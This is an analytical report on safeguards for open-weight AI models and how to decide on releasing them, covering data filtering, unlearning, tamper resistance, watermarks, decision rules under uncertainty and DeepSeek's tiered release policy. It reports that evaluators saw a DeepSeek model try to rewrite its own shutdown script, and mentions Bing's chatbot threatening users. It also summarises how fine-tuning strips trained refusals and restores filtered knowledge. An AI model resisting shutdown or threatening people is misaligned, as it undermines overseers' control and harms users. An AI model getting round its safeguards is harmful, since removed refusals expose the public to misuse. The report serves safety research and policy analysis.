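Developers can try to build durable safeguards into their models. A safeguard is durable if it still works after other people have the weights and try to remove it. Enough further training can undo any known safeguard, so durability depends on how much money, skill and data an attacker needs to remove it.

### What publication removes

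Monitoring, account bans and filters depend on the developer's servers, so the developer cannot enforce them once the weights are public. The same is true of the hidden labels that a service adds to AI-generated text and pictures. Tse and colleagues warn that without these labels, platforms and fact-checkers find it much harder to recognise fakes.

Only protections inside the weights travel with them, and the most common is training a model to refuse. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's open-weight model Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones. This helps against people who use the model as it comes. It does little against anyone willing to alter it, because a model that refuses to share knowledge still has that knowledge. Hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss without its trained refusals have appeared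 since its release, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

A model that never learned dangerous information needs no safeguard to suppress it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary web data and others on the same data without documents close to dangerous biology. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which removed about 8% of the collection. In the last stage of training, a gentler version used a second program to restore harmless documents that the word list had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

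The filtered models did much worse on questions about biology related to weapons, and on one version of the test they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated abilities. To simulate an attack, they then trained the models on the missing subject. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, or about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with other protections. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back either, so a company that customises such a model would be unlikely to weaken the safeguard by accident.

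The filter did not help when somebody supplied the information at the time of use. The filtered models answered well when a question came with a summary of the relevant scientific paper. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper needs the model less. This is reassuring for single facts, but less so for AI agents that search for many papers and combine them. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, but Casper and colleagues knew of no test of whether large models also search better in fields they know.

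Three experiments tried filtering on other material. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in and removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents and, at regular intervals during training, adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of them.

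| Experiment | Largest model | Effect before any attack | Retraining needed to restore the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Near chance on some questions about hazardous biology | Withstood up to 300 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | As weak in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing | 13 times as much as after a leading method of removing knowledge |
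| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Worse on viral proteins, almost unchanged on others | $47 to $79 of computing |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Worse in medicine, slightly worse in biology | 2.1 million tokens, against 0.1 million with filtering alone |

These results are hard to compare because the teams measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested how well models answered difficult questions and found that filtering alone withstood 300 million tokens of retraining. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well models predicted medical text and found that filtering alone withstood only 100,000. Their own method raised that to 2.1 million tokens, about twenty times as many, but this is still only about twenty books' worth of text, or 0.01% of what they had used to train the model.

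The cost of computing is therefore a weak barrier. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that even the long attack in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps of training can run thousands, and put more hope in the shortage of suitable data. The fairly harmless research dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly hazardous material should be harder to assemble. The protein experiment shows why this shortage matters, because the attackers already had the excluded data and needed little else.

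*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) retested the *Deep Ignorance* models and found that their resistance to tampering may not come from the missing knowledge. This conclusion covers only the paper's own runs and budget.

Nobody has published a comparable test on a frontier model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has about 400 times as many parameters as the largest model in the table. Encouragingly, Rathi and Radford, and separately Maiwald and colleagues, found that filtering held larger models back more than smaller ones. But a very capable model might also work out some of the missing facts from harmless text, which Casper and colleagues list as an open problem.

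### Why biology is easier to leave out than hacking

Filtering training data works best when an ability depends on precise facts that appear in relatively few documents. Specialist laboratory knowledge about dangerous viruses is one example, and a model can draft contracts or write software without it.

Filtering training data works less well on tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crime. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model has to recognise abuse to avoid it. Fraud poses a similar problem, because a model that can write a polite letter from a bank can also write a fake one, and developers could not remove every polite letter from the training data.

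Hacking has the same problem in a more serious form, because fixing a flaw takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method of marking hazardous knowledge so that a model learns to treat it differently. General text was enough to keep the model from refusing harmless questions about biology, but for computer security the researchers had to add more than 4,000 documents from that field.

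Models can also learn hacking through practice, as Z.AI's GLM-5.3 did, and filtering the documents it was trained on would not have removed those skills. Z.AI could have left out the hacking tasks, but ordinary programming exercises teach many of the same skills. Data filtering therefore helps least against cyberattacks, where the evidence that open models add risk has recently grown most.

Even in biology, developers have to decide how much to remove from the training data. Casper and colleagues conclude that leaving out an entire scientific field can produce a durable safeguard, while leaving out a niche topic does not. They also report that one attempt to filter gpt-oss's data was ineffective. The filters most likely to last therefore also remove the most useful knowledge, including knowledge a vaccine laboratory might want.

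### Changing a model that has already learned

Unlearning, which removes knowledge after training, would be more convenient because it works on models that already exist. A typical method trains the model further so that hazardous text scrambles its internal activity while other text leaves it unchanged. In ordinary tests this can work as well as filtering. But Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently reversed such methods within dozens of training steps, or a few hundred at most, probably because unlearning hides knowledge more than it erases it. When Glarou and Jaggi applied unlearning to their largest filtered model, the attacker needed only about 50% more retraining than with filtering alone.

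Unlearning did help with one weakness of filtering. In *Deep Ignorance*, it stopped models from using hazardous passages included with a question. However, none of the defences held when the researchers also retrained the models.

Some developers train a model to resist later tampering. They simulate attacks during training and adjust the weights until those attacks have little effect. Each method covers a narrow set of attacks, so other attacks may succeed. Developers often report that their models withstand thousands of hostile training examples, but outside testers have broken them after several hundred training steps. Models that resist for longer tend to lose general knowledge and fluency.

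*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, is more positive about weight locking, which changes a model's weights so that standard retraining works poorly but the model's initial behavior stays the same. The review reports that weight locking makes it harder to restore knowledge about viruses in open models trained on genomes. It still recommends several layers of protection because no single layer is sufficient.

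*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that steers hazardous knowledge into one part of the network during training. The developer then erases that part. In a test on a model trained on Wikipedia, this removed more biology knowledge than filtering the training data did, for the same loss of other knowledge. It was also less affected by mislabelled documents, which matters because accurate labels are expensive.

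Maiwald and colleagues note that this approach can produce two models from one training run. A developer could publish the version without the hazardous knowledge and offer the full version to vetted laboratories through a closed service. The vaccine researchers would keep their tool but would depend on the developer for it.

### Marks that trace copies

A watermark can help investigators work out which model they are dealing with, but it cannot stop misuse. The simplest watermarks come from the software that turns a model's calculations into text, and users can switch them off. Stronger ones are built into the weights, for example as a faint pattern in the numbers or an unusual response that the model gives to a secret prompt.

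Fine-tuning, compressing or merging a model can make current marks undetectable. Users may do this unintentionally, for example by compressing a model to run on modest hardware. Distillation can also defeat a mark, because it produces a new model. Researchers can instead compare two sets of weights to see whether one came from the other. Comparing a single pair takes little compute, but Casper and colleagues say that mapping all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and merged models with several parents remain difficult to trace.

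Everyone who downloads a public model gets the same mark, so if police found a marked model on a blackmailer's computer, they might learn which release it came from but not who had altered it. The marks could be more useful to a company such as Moonshot, which wants large hosts to pay for K3 and could use a mark to show that a service was running the model without an agreement. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to invest in tracing that they lack for most other safeguards.

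### Who would pay for a durable safeguard

A safeguard that kept hazardous knowledge out of published models for years would ease the conflict between openness and security. Businesses and researchers could use stronger open models, and governments would have less reason to restrict them. But the developer that paid for the safeguard would get only a small part of this benefit, because its customers compare models by ability and most of the people the safeguard would protect are not its customers.

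A single developer also achieves little if its rivals do nothing. Reflection removed personal data and sexual content from Beam's training data, but postponed filtering for specific dangers until future models. Beam then scored 61% on a test of laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, narrowly the highest of 13 open models, compared with a reference score of 31% for human experts. Reflection nevertheless rated Beam's biological risk as limited, partly because comparable open models know about as much. This is a reasonable use of marginal risk, but if every developer reasons this way, none has a reason to filter first.

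Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025. Six reports mentioned selecting data for safety in some way, usually in a paragraph or less, and none mentioned training against tampering. Developers may do more than they report, but Casper and colleagues think private incentives are limited, and call the science of managing these risks a "collective good".

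The main argument for public funding is that finding out which safeguards work is expensive, but every developer can then use the result. The *Deep Ignorance* team published its code and models, and its filter costs little to run. The work had public support, since several of the researchers came from AISI and the attacks ran partly on Isambard, a British public computing cluster. More public money could pay for tests on much larger models and for independent teams to attack each new method.

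Özcan and colleagues also want more investment, but they think developers that are serious about openness should put as much effort into safety as into releasing models. If governments paid for everything, they would be subsidising some very rich companies. Public funding is easier to justify for shared research than for applying its results to a company's own product.

Critics doubt that the research will produce durable enough safeguards. If restoring the missing knowledge costs an attacker $50,000, mostly for data, sharing the altered model with a thousand people lowers the cost to $50 each. Filtering may still reduce the number of altered copies, because few of the many hobbyists who want a model that never refuses would spend months collecting material on dangerous viruses.

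Governments also risk relying on a safeguard too soon. Rosati and colleagues published their challenge to *Deep Ignorance* fourteen months after the study appeared. If a government had approved a dangerous model because of the first result, the second would have come too late. Governments would also struggle to check that a developer had left the material out. Cryptographic proofs could show this in principle, but they currently need far too much computing for a large model.

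DNA screening and faster software updates work against every model, including those from developers that ignore safeguards. A government with a small budget should probably pay for these first. Research on filtering is also cheap enough to fund, especially for biology, where even an imperfect safeguard could give slower defences more time.

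## How to decide when the probabilities are unknown

Nobody knows how long a published model's safeguards will hold or how much harm the model could do, but its developer still has to decide whether to publish it, withhold it or wait. Because publication is permanent, only waiting keeps the other two options open, and economists have worked out the value of that flexibility.

### What waiting is worth

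The idea comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a piece of wilderness that somebody wants to develop. Clearing the land is irreversible, but an owner who waits can still build later, and may by then know more about what the wilderness is worth. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

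Option value is the extra value of being able to act on later knowledge. According to the OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, it depends on uncertainty, an irreversible step, and a chance to learn by waiting. It does not depend on risk aversion, so even someone who cares only about average results should take it into account.

An invented case shows how this applies to a model. Suppose an open release would bring benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. There is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case releasing it also causes harm of 300. Releasing it now is worth

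$$20 - 0.05 \times 300 = 5$$

Never releasing it is worth 0, so a developer that had to choose between now and never would publish. But suppose the developer can keep the model closed for one period and find out for certain whether it is dangerous. It loses the first period's benefit, then publishes only if the model is harmless:

$$0.95 \times 10 = 9.5$$

Waiting is better by 4.5, although it gives up half the benefit. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates this net advantage from the value of the learning alone. In the example, the learning is worth the full 9.5, because a developer that waited and learned nothing would end up with 0. It would still expect to lose 5 by publishing in the second period, so it would keep the model closed.

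Waiting can prevent two kinds of mistake. If the chance of danger is between about 3.4% and 6.7%, a developer that overlooks the option of waiting will publish the model too soon. Above 6.7%, it will keep the model closed for good, and even if the model is harmless, the developer will probably never find out.

Real tests are sometimes inconclusive. Let r be the probability that waiting settles the question. If it does not, the developer keeps the model closed and gets nothing, so waiting is worth 9.5r, which exceeds 5 only when r is above about 0.53. A pause is therefore worth little unless somebody uses it to run tests that could change the decision. If Krueger is right that existing tests can show danger but not safety, r may often be too low to justify waiting.

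The other numbers matter just as much. If the harm were 100 instead of 300, releasing now would be worth 15 and waiting would be a mistake. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests that found option value mattered less than getting the ordinary estimates right, such as the forests' value to the rest of the world. Few developers have made such estimates for an open release.

### When a rival may publish anyway

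So far the developer has been the only one deciding. Now suppose there is a probability q that a rival publishes an equivalent model at the end of the first period, whatever the tests show. Society then gets the second period's benefit of 10 and an expected harm of 15, for a total of −5. If waiting always settles the question, it is worth

$$9.5(1 - q) - 5q = 9.5 - 14.5q$$

| Chance that the rival publishes | Waiting, if it always settles the question | Waiting, if it settles the question 80% of the time | Releasing now |
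|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5 | 7.6 | 5 |
| 20% | 6.6 | 5.1 | 5 |
| 40% | 3.7 | 2.6 | 5 |
| 100% | −5 | −5 | 5 |

Waiting stops being worthwhile once the rival's chance of publishing passes about 31%, or 21% if the tests work only four times in five. A developer therefore gains little by holding back a model that only matches what others are about to release. It gains much more if it is well ahead of every other open developer, which is also when people least understand the model's dangers.

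The calculation does not account for defenders using the time to prepare. If the rival is certain to publish, waiting is better than releasing now only if defenders can cut the harm from 300 to below 100 in that time. If the rival has a 50% chance of publishing, they need to cut it to below 190. So even a developer that cannot prevent a rival's release may have reason to delay its own, provided people are repairing systems in the meantime.

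Expectations about rivals can also be self-fulfilling. If two developers each think there is a 40% chance that the other will publish, both will publish immediately, although everyone would be better off if both waited. An agreement to wait would solve this only if it covered every developer that could release a similar model.

### Three ways to choose

The 5% in the example was invented, and nobody can look up the real figure. When people cannot agree on the probabilities that matter, they face deep uncertainty. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) describes how decision theory handles this. The decision maker lists the available choices and the possible states of the world, and assigns a value to each combination. Then they discard any choice that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Most people agree up to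 this point, but there are several reasonable ways to choose among the remaining options.

A second invented case compares three of these rules. The model may turn out to be harmless, dangerous at a time when defences are ready, or dangerous when they are not. The developer can publish the weights, release the model in stages or keep it closed. The best result under each rule is in bold.

| Choice | Harmless (90%) | Dangerous, defences ready (8%) | Dangerous, no defences (2%) | Expected value | Largest regret | Worst case |
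|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 10 | 4 | −60 | **8.12** | 60 | −60 |
| Staged release | 8 | 5 | −8 | 7.44 | **8** | −8 |
| Staying closed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | **0** |

Each choice is best in one of the futures, so the developer cannot discard any of them at the start.

**Expected value.** This rule multiplies each result by its probability and adds them up. If w(c, s) is the value of choice c in state s, and p(s) is the probability of that state, the developer looks for

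$$\max_c \sum_s p(s)\,w(c,s)$$

Open release comes out ahead by 0.68, but this result depends on the chance of danger without defences, which nobody can measure. If the chance of danger with defences ready stays at 8%, staged release overtakes open release once the chance of danger without defences exceeds about 3.3%. No existing evidence could settle whether that chance is 2% or 4%. Justifying a closed model would take a much higher estimate, about 49%.

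**Best worst case.** The statistician Abraham Wald studied a rule that needs no probabilities, because it compares only the worst result of each choice:

$$\max_c \min_s w(c,s)$$

Under a rule that compares only the worst results, staying closed is the best choice because its worst result is 0. That would be true even if the chance of disaster were one in a billion. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, finds this rule often too conservative. Applied consistently, the rule would also have kept most useful technologies off the market.

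**Least maximum regret.** Leonard Savage, another statistician, thought Wald's rule too pessimistic and in 1951 suggested looking at regret, the gap between what a choice achieves and the best anyone could have achieved in the same state:

$$\min_c \max_s \left[\max_d w(d,s) - w(c,s)\right]$$

If the model is dangerous and defences are not ready, a developer that published it regrets losing 60. If the model is harmless, a developer that kept it closed regrets missing 10. The regret from staged release is never more than 8, so staged release is the choice under this rule. The rule counts missed benefits as well as harms, which suits a dispute in which both sides fear a serious mistake.

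Climate researchers apply the rule to real policies. For *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), researchers assembled 100 versions of an economic climate model from the published literature, derived a policy from each, and looked for the policy that would cause the least regret if another version turned out to be true. This led them to favour faster emissions cuts.

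Choosing the option with the smallest largest regret has a drawback, because adding an option that nobody would choose can reverse the decision. Suppose somebody proposes keeping the model closed and paying for emergency repairs, worth −5, 2 and 5 in the three futures. The proposal's largest regret is 15, so nobody would choose it. But it raises the best possible result in the future without defences from 0 to 5, which increases the largest regret from staged release to 13. Staying closed without the repairs, with a largest regret of 10, then replaces staged release as the best choice.

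Dominitz and Manski have argued for the regret rule in earlier work, but they say that decision theory does not rank any of the three rules above the others. They consider it more important to get the list of possible states right. If the developer leaves danger without defences off the list, open release causes the least regret and staged release has the best worst case. Whoever draws up the list may therefore have more influence than whoever picks the rule. The theory also covers only possibilities that somebody has thought of, so it cannot be used to weigh the "unforeseen" risks and benefits that NTIA asked about.

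### Plans that hold up in many futures

Planners who use robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the American research institute RAND, start with proposed plans. They don't first try to agree on probabilities and then work out the best choice, as planners usually do. They run each plan through a computer model of hundreds or thousands of futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. Then they revise the plan to cope with those conditions and test it again. They want a plan that does acceptably well in most futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

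An early study compared a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology and a combination of the two across 1,611 simulated futures. All the futures were consistent with the economic record from 1950 to 2000, but their projected emissions differed by up to a factor of ten. The combination performed well across these futures.

A very small version of this method uses the payoffs above and varies only the chance of danger without defences, keeping the chance of danger with defences at 8%.

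| Chance of danger without defences | Open release | Staged release | Staying closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.52 | 7.76 | 0 |
| 2% | 8.12 | 7.44 | 0 |
| 5% | 6.02 | 6.96 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.52 | 6.16 | 0 |
| 20% | −4.48 | 4.56 | 0 |

Someone who is sure this danger does not exist gives up 1.76 by accepting staged release, while someone who thinks it has a 20% chance would give up 9.04 by accepting open release. So they have good reason to agree on staged release, even if they never agree on the probability.

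A full analysis would also vary how soon a rival publishes, how fast hospitals install updates and how much small developers lose by waiting. It might show, for example, that staged release fails mainly when a rival publishes within three months. The developer could then plan what to do if a rival seems about to publish.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) examines the philosophical case for choosing plans that are good enough across a wide range of futures, drawing partly on voting theory. This approach can go wrong if every simulated future gets one vote, because an analyst can then double the influence of disasters by simulating twice as many of them, without ever stating a probability.

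Which option does best also depends on the definition of "good enough". If it means a result of at least 4, open and staged release each pass in two of the three futures, and staying closed passes in none. If it means anything above −10, staged release and staying closed pass in all three. The method makes people state their standard openly, but it does not determine which standard they should adopt.

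Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, hopes that working through many models together can repair the "fractured conversations" among experts, officials and the public. That takes time, and Z.AI gave its security partners only two weeks with GLM-5.3 before publishing it. The method is therefore better suited to a government's general policy on open models than to a decision about one release.

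### An economic case for going slowly

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) extend the idea of option value from one decision to a whole economy. In their model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may lead to a disaster. If it does, some industries that have switched cannot go back, and the damage is larger the more capable the technology has become.

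An industry should switch when its yearly gain exceeds the expected loss:

$$\text{yearly gain} > \mu \lambda \eta \times \text{lasting loss}$$

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then occur, and η is the chance that the industry cannot give it up. In the numerical example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%, so an industry should hold back at first unless its yearly gain is more than 0.5% of what it stands to lose.

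Each year without a disaster makes the dangerous case less likely. After t quiet years,

$$\mu(t) = \frac{0.2\,e^{-0.05t}}{0.8 + 0.2\,e^{-0.05t}}$$

One year without a disaster lowers the probability only from 20% to 19.2%. Twenty such years lower it to about 8%, and forty to about 3%. The industries that would suffer the least damage should switch to the new technology first, and the others should follow as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

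Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. Faster improvement also makes the damage from a disaster grow faster. And when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a delay of a few years sacrifices relatively little. The result holds only when the damage would be large. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

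Companies would adopt the technology too quickly if left alone, because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each industry could correct this. If that is impractical, the government could let low-risk industries use the technology freely and make the others wait. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox.

This makes a respectable argument for releasing capable models in stages, but several of the assumptions do not suit open weights. In Acemoglu and Lensman's theoretical model, the government can let schools adopt a technology while keeping it out of power stations. It has much less control over who uses an AI model once the weights are public. Their theoretical model also has society learning about the danger at the same speed however few people use the technology, but much of the evidence about open models comes from people using them. Acemoglu and Lensman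 acknowledge that a need to learn by experience could justify some early adoption.

The model leaves out rival countries that might go ahead regardless. It also assumes that the government is neutral towards risk. A government more averse to disaster might go even more slowly, while better ways of preventing misuse could justify going faster. Acemoglu and Lensman admit that there is a "huge amount of uncertainty" about the numbers, so the figures of 40 and 60 years are best read as illustrations. Open developers usually catch up with closed ones within months.

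Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, reaches a different policy conclusion. He finds that rules applied after harm occurs, particularly liability, work better than advance restrictions in many situations. A company that may have to pay damages has a reason to use what it knows about its own product to prevent harm, and harmless products reach the market without delay. But liability works only if a court can identify who is responsible and make them pay. Victims may never learn which open model an attacker used, the developer may be abroad, and a serious attack could cost more than the developer owns. Liability works better for a company that builds a product on an open model and sells it to known customers.

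### How much evidence to demand before acting

In September 2024, during the debate over SB 1047, California's bill on frontier model safety, seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They wrote that if governments pursue "highly committal" policy, the evidence of risk should meet a high standard. They feared that a law passed without a clear understanding of the danger could do more harm than good. They said, for example, that the limits on training computation in existing rules had no solid evidence behind them.

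In the meantime, they asked for research on marginal risk, more openness from developers, early warning of dangerous abilities, and a blueprint that matches possible developments with responses. People who disagree about whether large AI-assisted cyberattacks are likely might still agree on what to do if one happens.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that governments that wait for evidence will see a distorted sample of it. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on how it happened. Researchers also study what they can easily measure, and many of them have received money from the industry. Past success is also a poor guide to rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

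Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies delayed regulation for years by asking for more research. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the seventeen signatories had business affiliations that the statement did not disclose. One was a vice-president at Meta, then a leading publisher of open weights. A general note that some authors had unlisted affiliations was later added to the statement. These undisclosed ties are a good reason to check the statement's argument carefully, but they do not refute it.

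The most useful part of the reply is its distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen process rules, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine of the fifteen fully in place and the United States had one.

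The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also favour reporting of harms and think a register of capable models might help. The groups still disagree mainly about whether governments should require developers to take such steps before knowing which risks are serious. In the first invented case, rules that require testing and disclosure raise r, the chance that waiting settles the question. Complying with them mostly takes staff time, and a government can drop them later, so the case for acting early is stronger for these rules than for a ban.

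Casper and colleagues answer the complaint about cost by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do much of this work. Those promises do not help a university or a small non-profit that publishes a model. Some of the rules, such as regular reports on how people use a model, suit closed models better than open ones.

The dispute over evidence for open models is largely about whether developers may release a model by default. Much of the evidence about how people use a model, for good or harm, appears only after its release. If the public must prove harm before the government may restrict a release, the model will already be out by the time anyone can prove it. But few capable models will ever be open if developers must first prove that they are safe.

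Who supplies the evidence also matters. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on American AI policy, distinguishes issue advocates, who use evidence to narrow the choice to a policy they already favour, from honest brokers, who use it to widen the choice. Regulated companies can also gain influence by submitting more material, and more technical material, than anyone else. An agency that only asks for evidence, as NTIA did, may therefore need its own staff who can find what the comments left out.

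### Restrictions that outlast their reasons

A government can repeal a restriction on open models but may not be able to undo its effects. Start-ups that depended on open models may have shut down, and their engineers may have taken other jobs. Developers of closed models that gained customers have a reason to lobby to keep the restriction. The OECD makes a similar point about climate policy, where society can regret both the warming it failed to prevent and the money it spent on prevention.

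To include this risk in the first invented case, suppose a temporary restriction has a probability k of becoming permanent even though the tests show that the model is harmless. Waiting is then worth 9.5(1 − k), which is better than releasing now only if k is below about 47%. An expiry date would lower k, because supporters of the restriction would have to win the argument again, but the restriction could then lapse before the tests are finished.

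Wrongly restricting open models is easier to reverse than releasing a dangerous one. A country that loses its open developers can pay to support new ones or use models from abroad, but it cannot recall a dangerous model once it has been released openly. If a model is probably harmless, though, a lasting restriction may be the more likely mistake.

Governments can also prepare without choosing either side. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should build their capacity to regulate now, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI. For instance, a government that hires people who can test models can still choose not to restrict open releases. The argument is strongest for anyone who thinks AI might transform society within a few years, which Winter and Bullock acknowledge they do not try to prove.

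*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that regulators need to be able to act early, scale up their response quickly and adjust it as conditions change. However, rules that are easy to change make it harder for companies to plan. A company deciding whether to spend a year building on open models wants to know that the rules will be the same when it finishes.

### Weighing innovation, competition and security

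The payoffs in these examples put every effect on a single scale. A value of 10 for open release might combine new medical software, lower prices and a hospital's independence from a foreign supplier, while −60 might represent stolen records and closed emergency wards. Someone has to decide how much each of these effects is worth relative to the others.

Economists can express some of these effects in money. Nagle and Yue estimated what customers would save by switching to open models, and insurers can estimate the cost of a cyberattack. It is much harder to put a price on a speech model for te reo Māori or on a country's ability to run its public services without a rival's permission. CSET warns that the effects of open models differ in kind, so a longer list of benefits than risks does not mean the benefits are greater.

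Experts cannot remove this difficulty by measuring more carefully, because a risk assessment depends on value judgments, even when a technical team makes them. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that the planning stage of an assessment determines which effects receive attention and how much risk is acceptable.

One way to make the choices visible is to score each option on each interest separately and then state how much each interest counts. In this invented example, scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher security score means less misuse.

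| Choice | Innovation | Competition | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Staged release | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Staying closed | 3 | 2 | 8 |

Suppose security has a weight of w and the other two share the rest equally. The totals are

$$\text{open} = 8.5 - 5.5w, \qquad \text{staged} = 5.5 + 1.5w, \qquad \text{closed} = 2.5 + 5.5w$$

Open release has the highest total when w, the weight on security, is below about 43%, staged release when it is between 43% and 75%, and staying closed when it is higher. Two ministers who give security 50% and 70% don't need to agree on the weight, because both should choose staged release. If one of them gives it 30% instead, they disagree about values, and another study of hacking ability will not resolve that. If they agree on the weights but still prefer different options, they must disagree about the scores, and a study could help settle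 those.

Explicit weights also make inconsistency easier to see. A ministry that gives security a weight of 80% when it considers open models, but 20% when it buys a closed model from a foreign supplier, should have to explain why. It might have a good reason, since security can mean preventing misuse in the first decision and avoiding dependence in the second. If so, it should score misuse and dependence separately.

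The weights are less precise than they look. A weight of 50% means nothing until people know what scores of 0 and 10 stand for. If an analyst stretched the security scale so that the same options scored 1, 9 and 10, staged release would score higher overall than open release above a weight of about 27% instead of 43%, even though the models had not changed. The totals also don't show who gains and who loses. Software companies may get most of the benefit of an open release while hospitals bear most of the harm, and a minister may want the companies to help pay for the hospitals' defences before agreeing to the release.

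Some people refuse to accept certain harms in exchange for any benefit. They would first rule out any release that might help someone start a pandemic, and weigh the other interests only for the models that remain. Tse and colleagues propose red lines of this kind. But since no test can reduce the chance of disaster to zero, anyone who draws such a line still has to say how small a chance they will accept.

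## Release rules that developers set in advance

Before it starts training a model, a developer can decide what would stop it from publishing that model. The decision is harder later, when the company has spent the money and customers are waiting. To set the rule, the developer has to choose the tests, sort the possible results into release tiers, attach conditions to each tier and name the people who decide. It can do this without knowing what the model will be capable of, because it only has to decide how it will respond to each possible result.

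### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its rules on 3 December 2026. The company reaffirmed that it would keep releasing open weights, but for the first time listed conditions under which it would withhold them. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that the company approves its hosted service and its weights separately, so a model that qualifies for the website may not qualify for download.

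The rules cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to the journalist 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, DeepSeek's definition of loss of control includes a model copying itself, deceiving people, seeking power and resisting changes to its goals. Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that openness makes loss of control worse, but DeepSeek tests for it before publishing weights.

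In each area, testers ask what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk to an acceptable level. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) distinguishes a model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to do so from one that tends to. For open weights, the testers also run the tests with the service's filters switched off. In Concordia AI's recent evaluation of a DeepSeek model, the model attempted to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% with them.

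DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest models anyone can download and with the leading closed models. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), it makes these comparisons separately for each risk area and ignores the model's overall ranking.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
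|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the best open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, strict protections, tests without filters, consideration of a staged release, committee approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that shows a sufficient safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally, and committee approval |

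In a red-line analysis, DeepSeek staff estimate how close the model comes to outcomes the company considers unacceptable. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that DeepSeek bases its five red lines on a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026) lists what staff record for each harm: its severity, its likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, and how much the model adds, on its own and together with earlier releases. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek may pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

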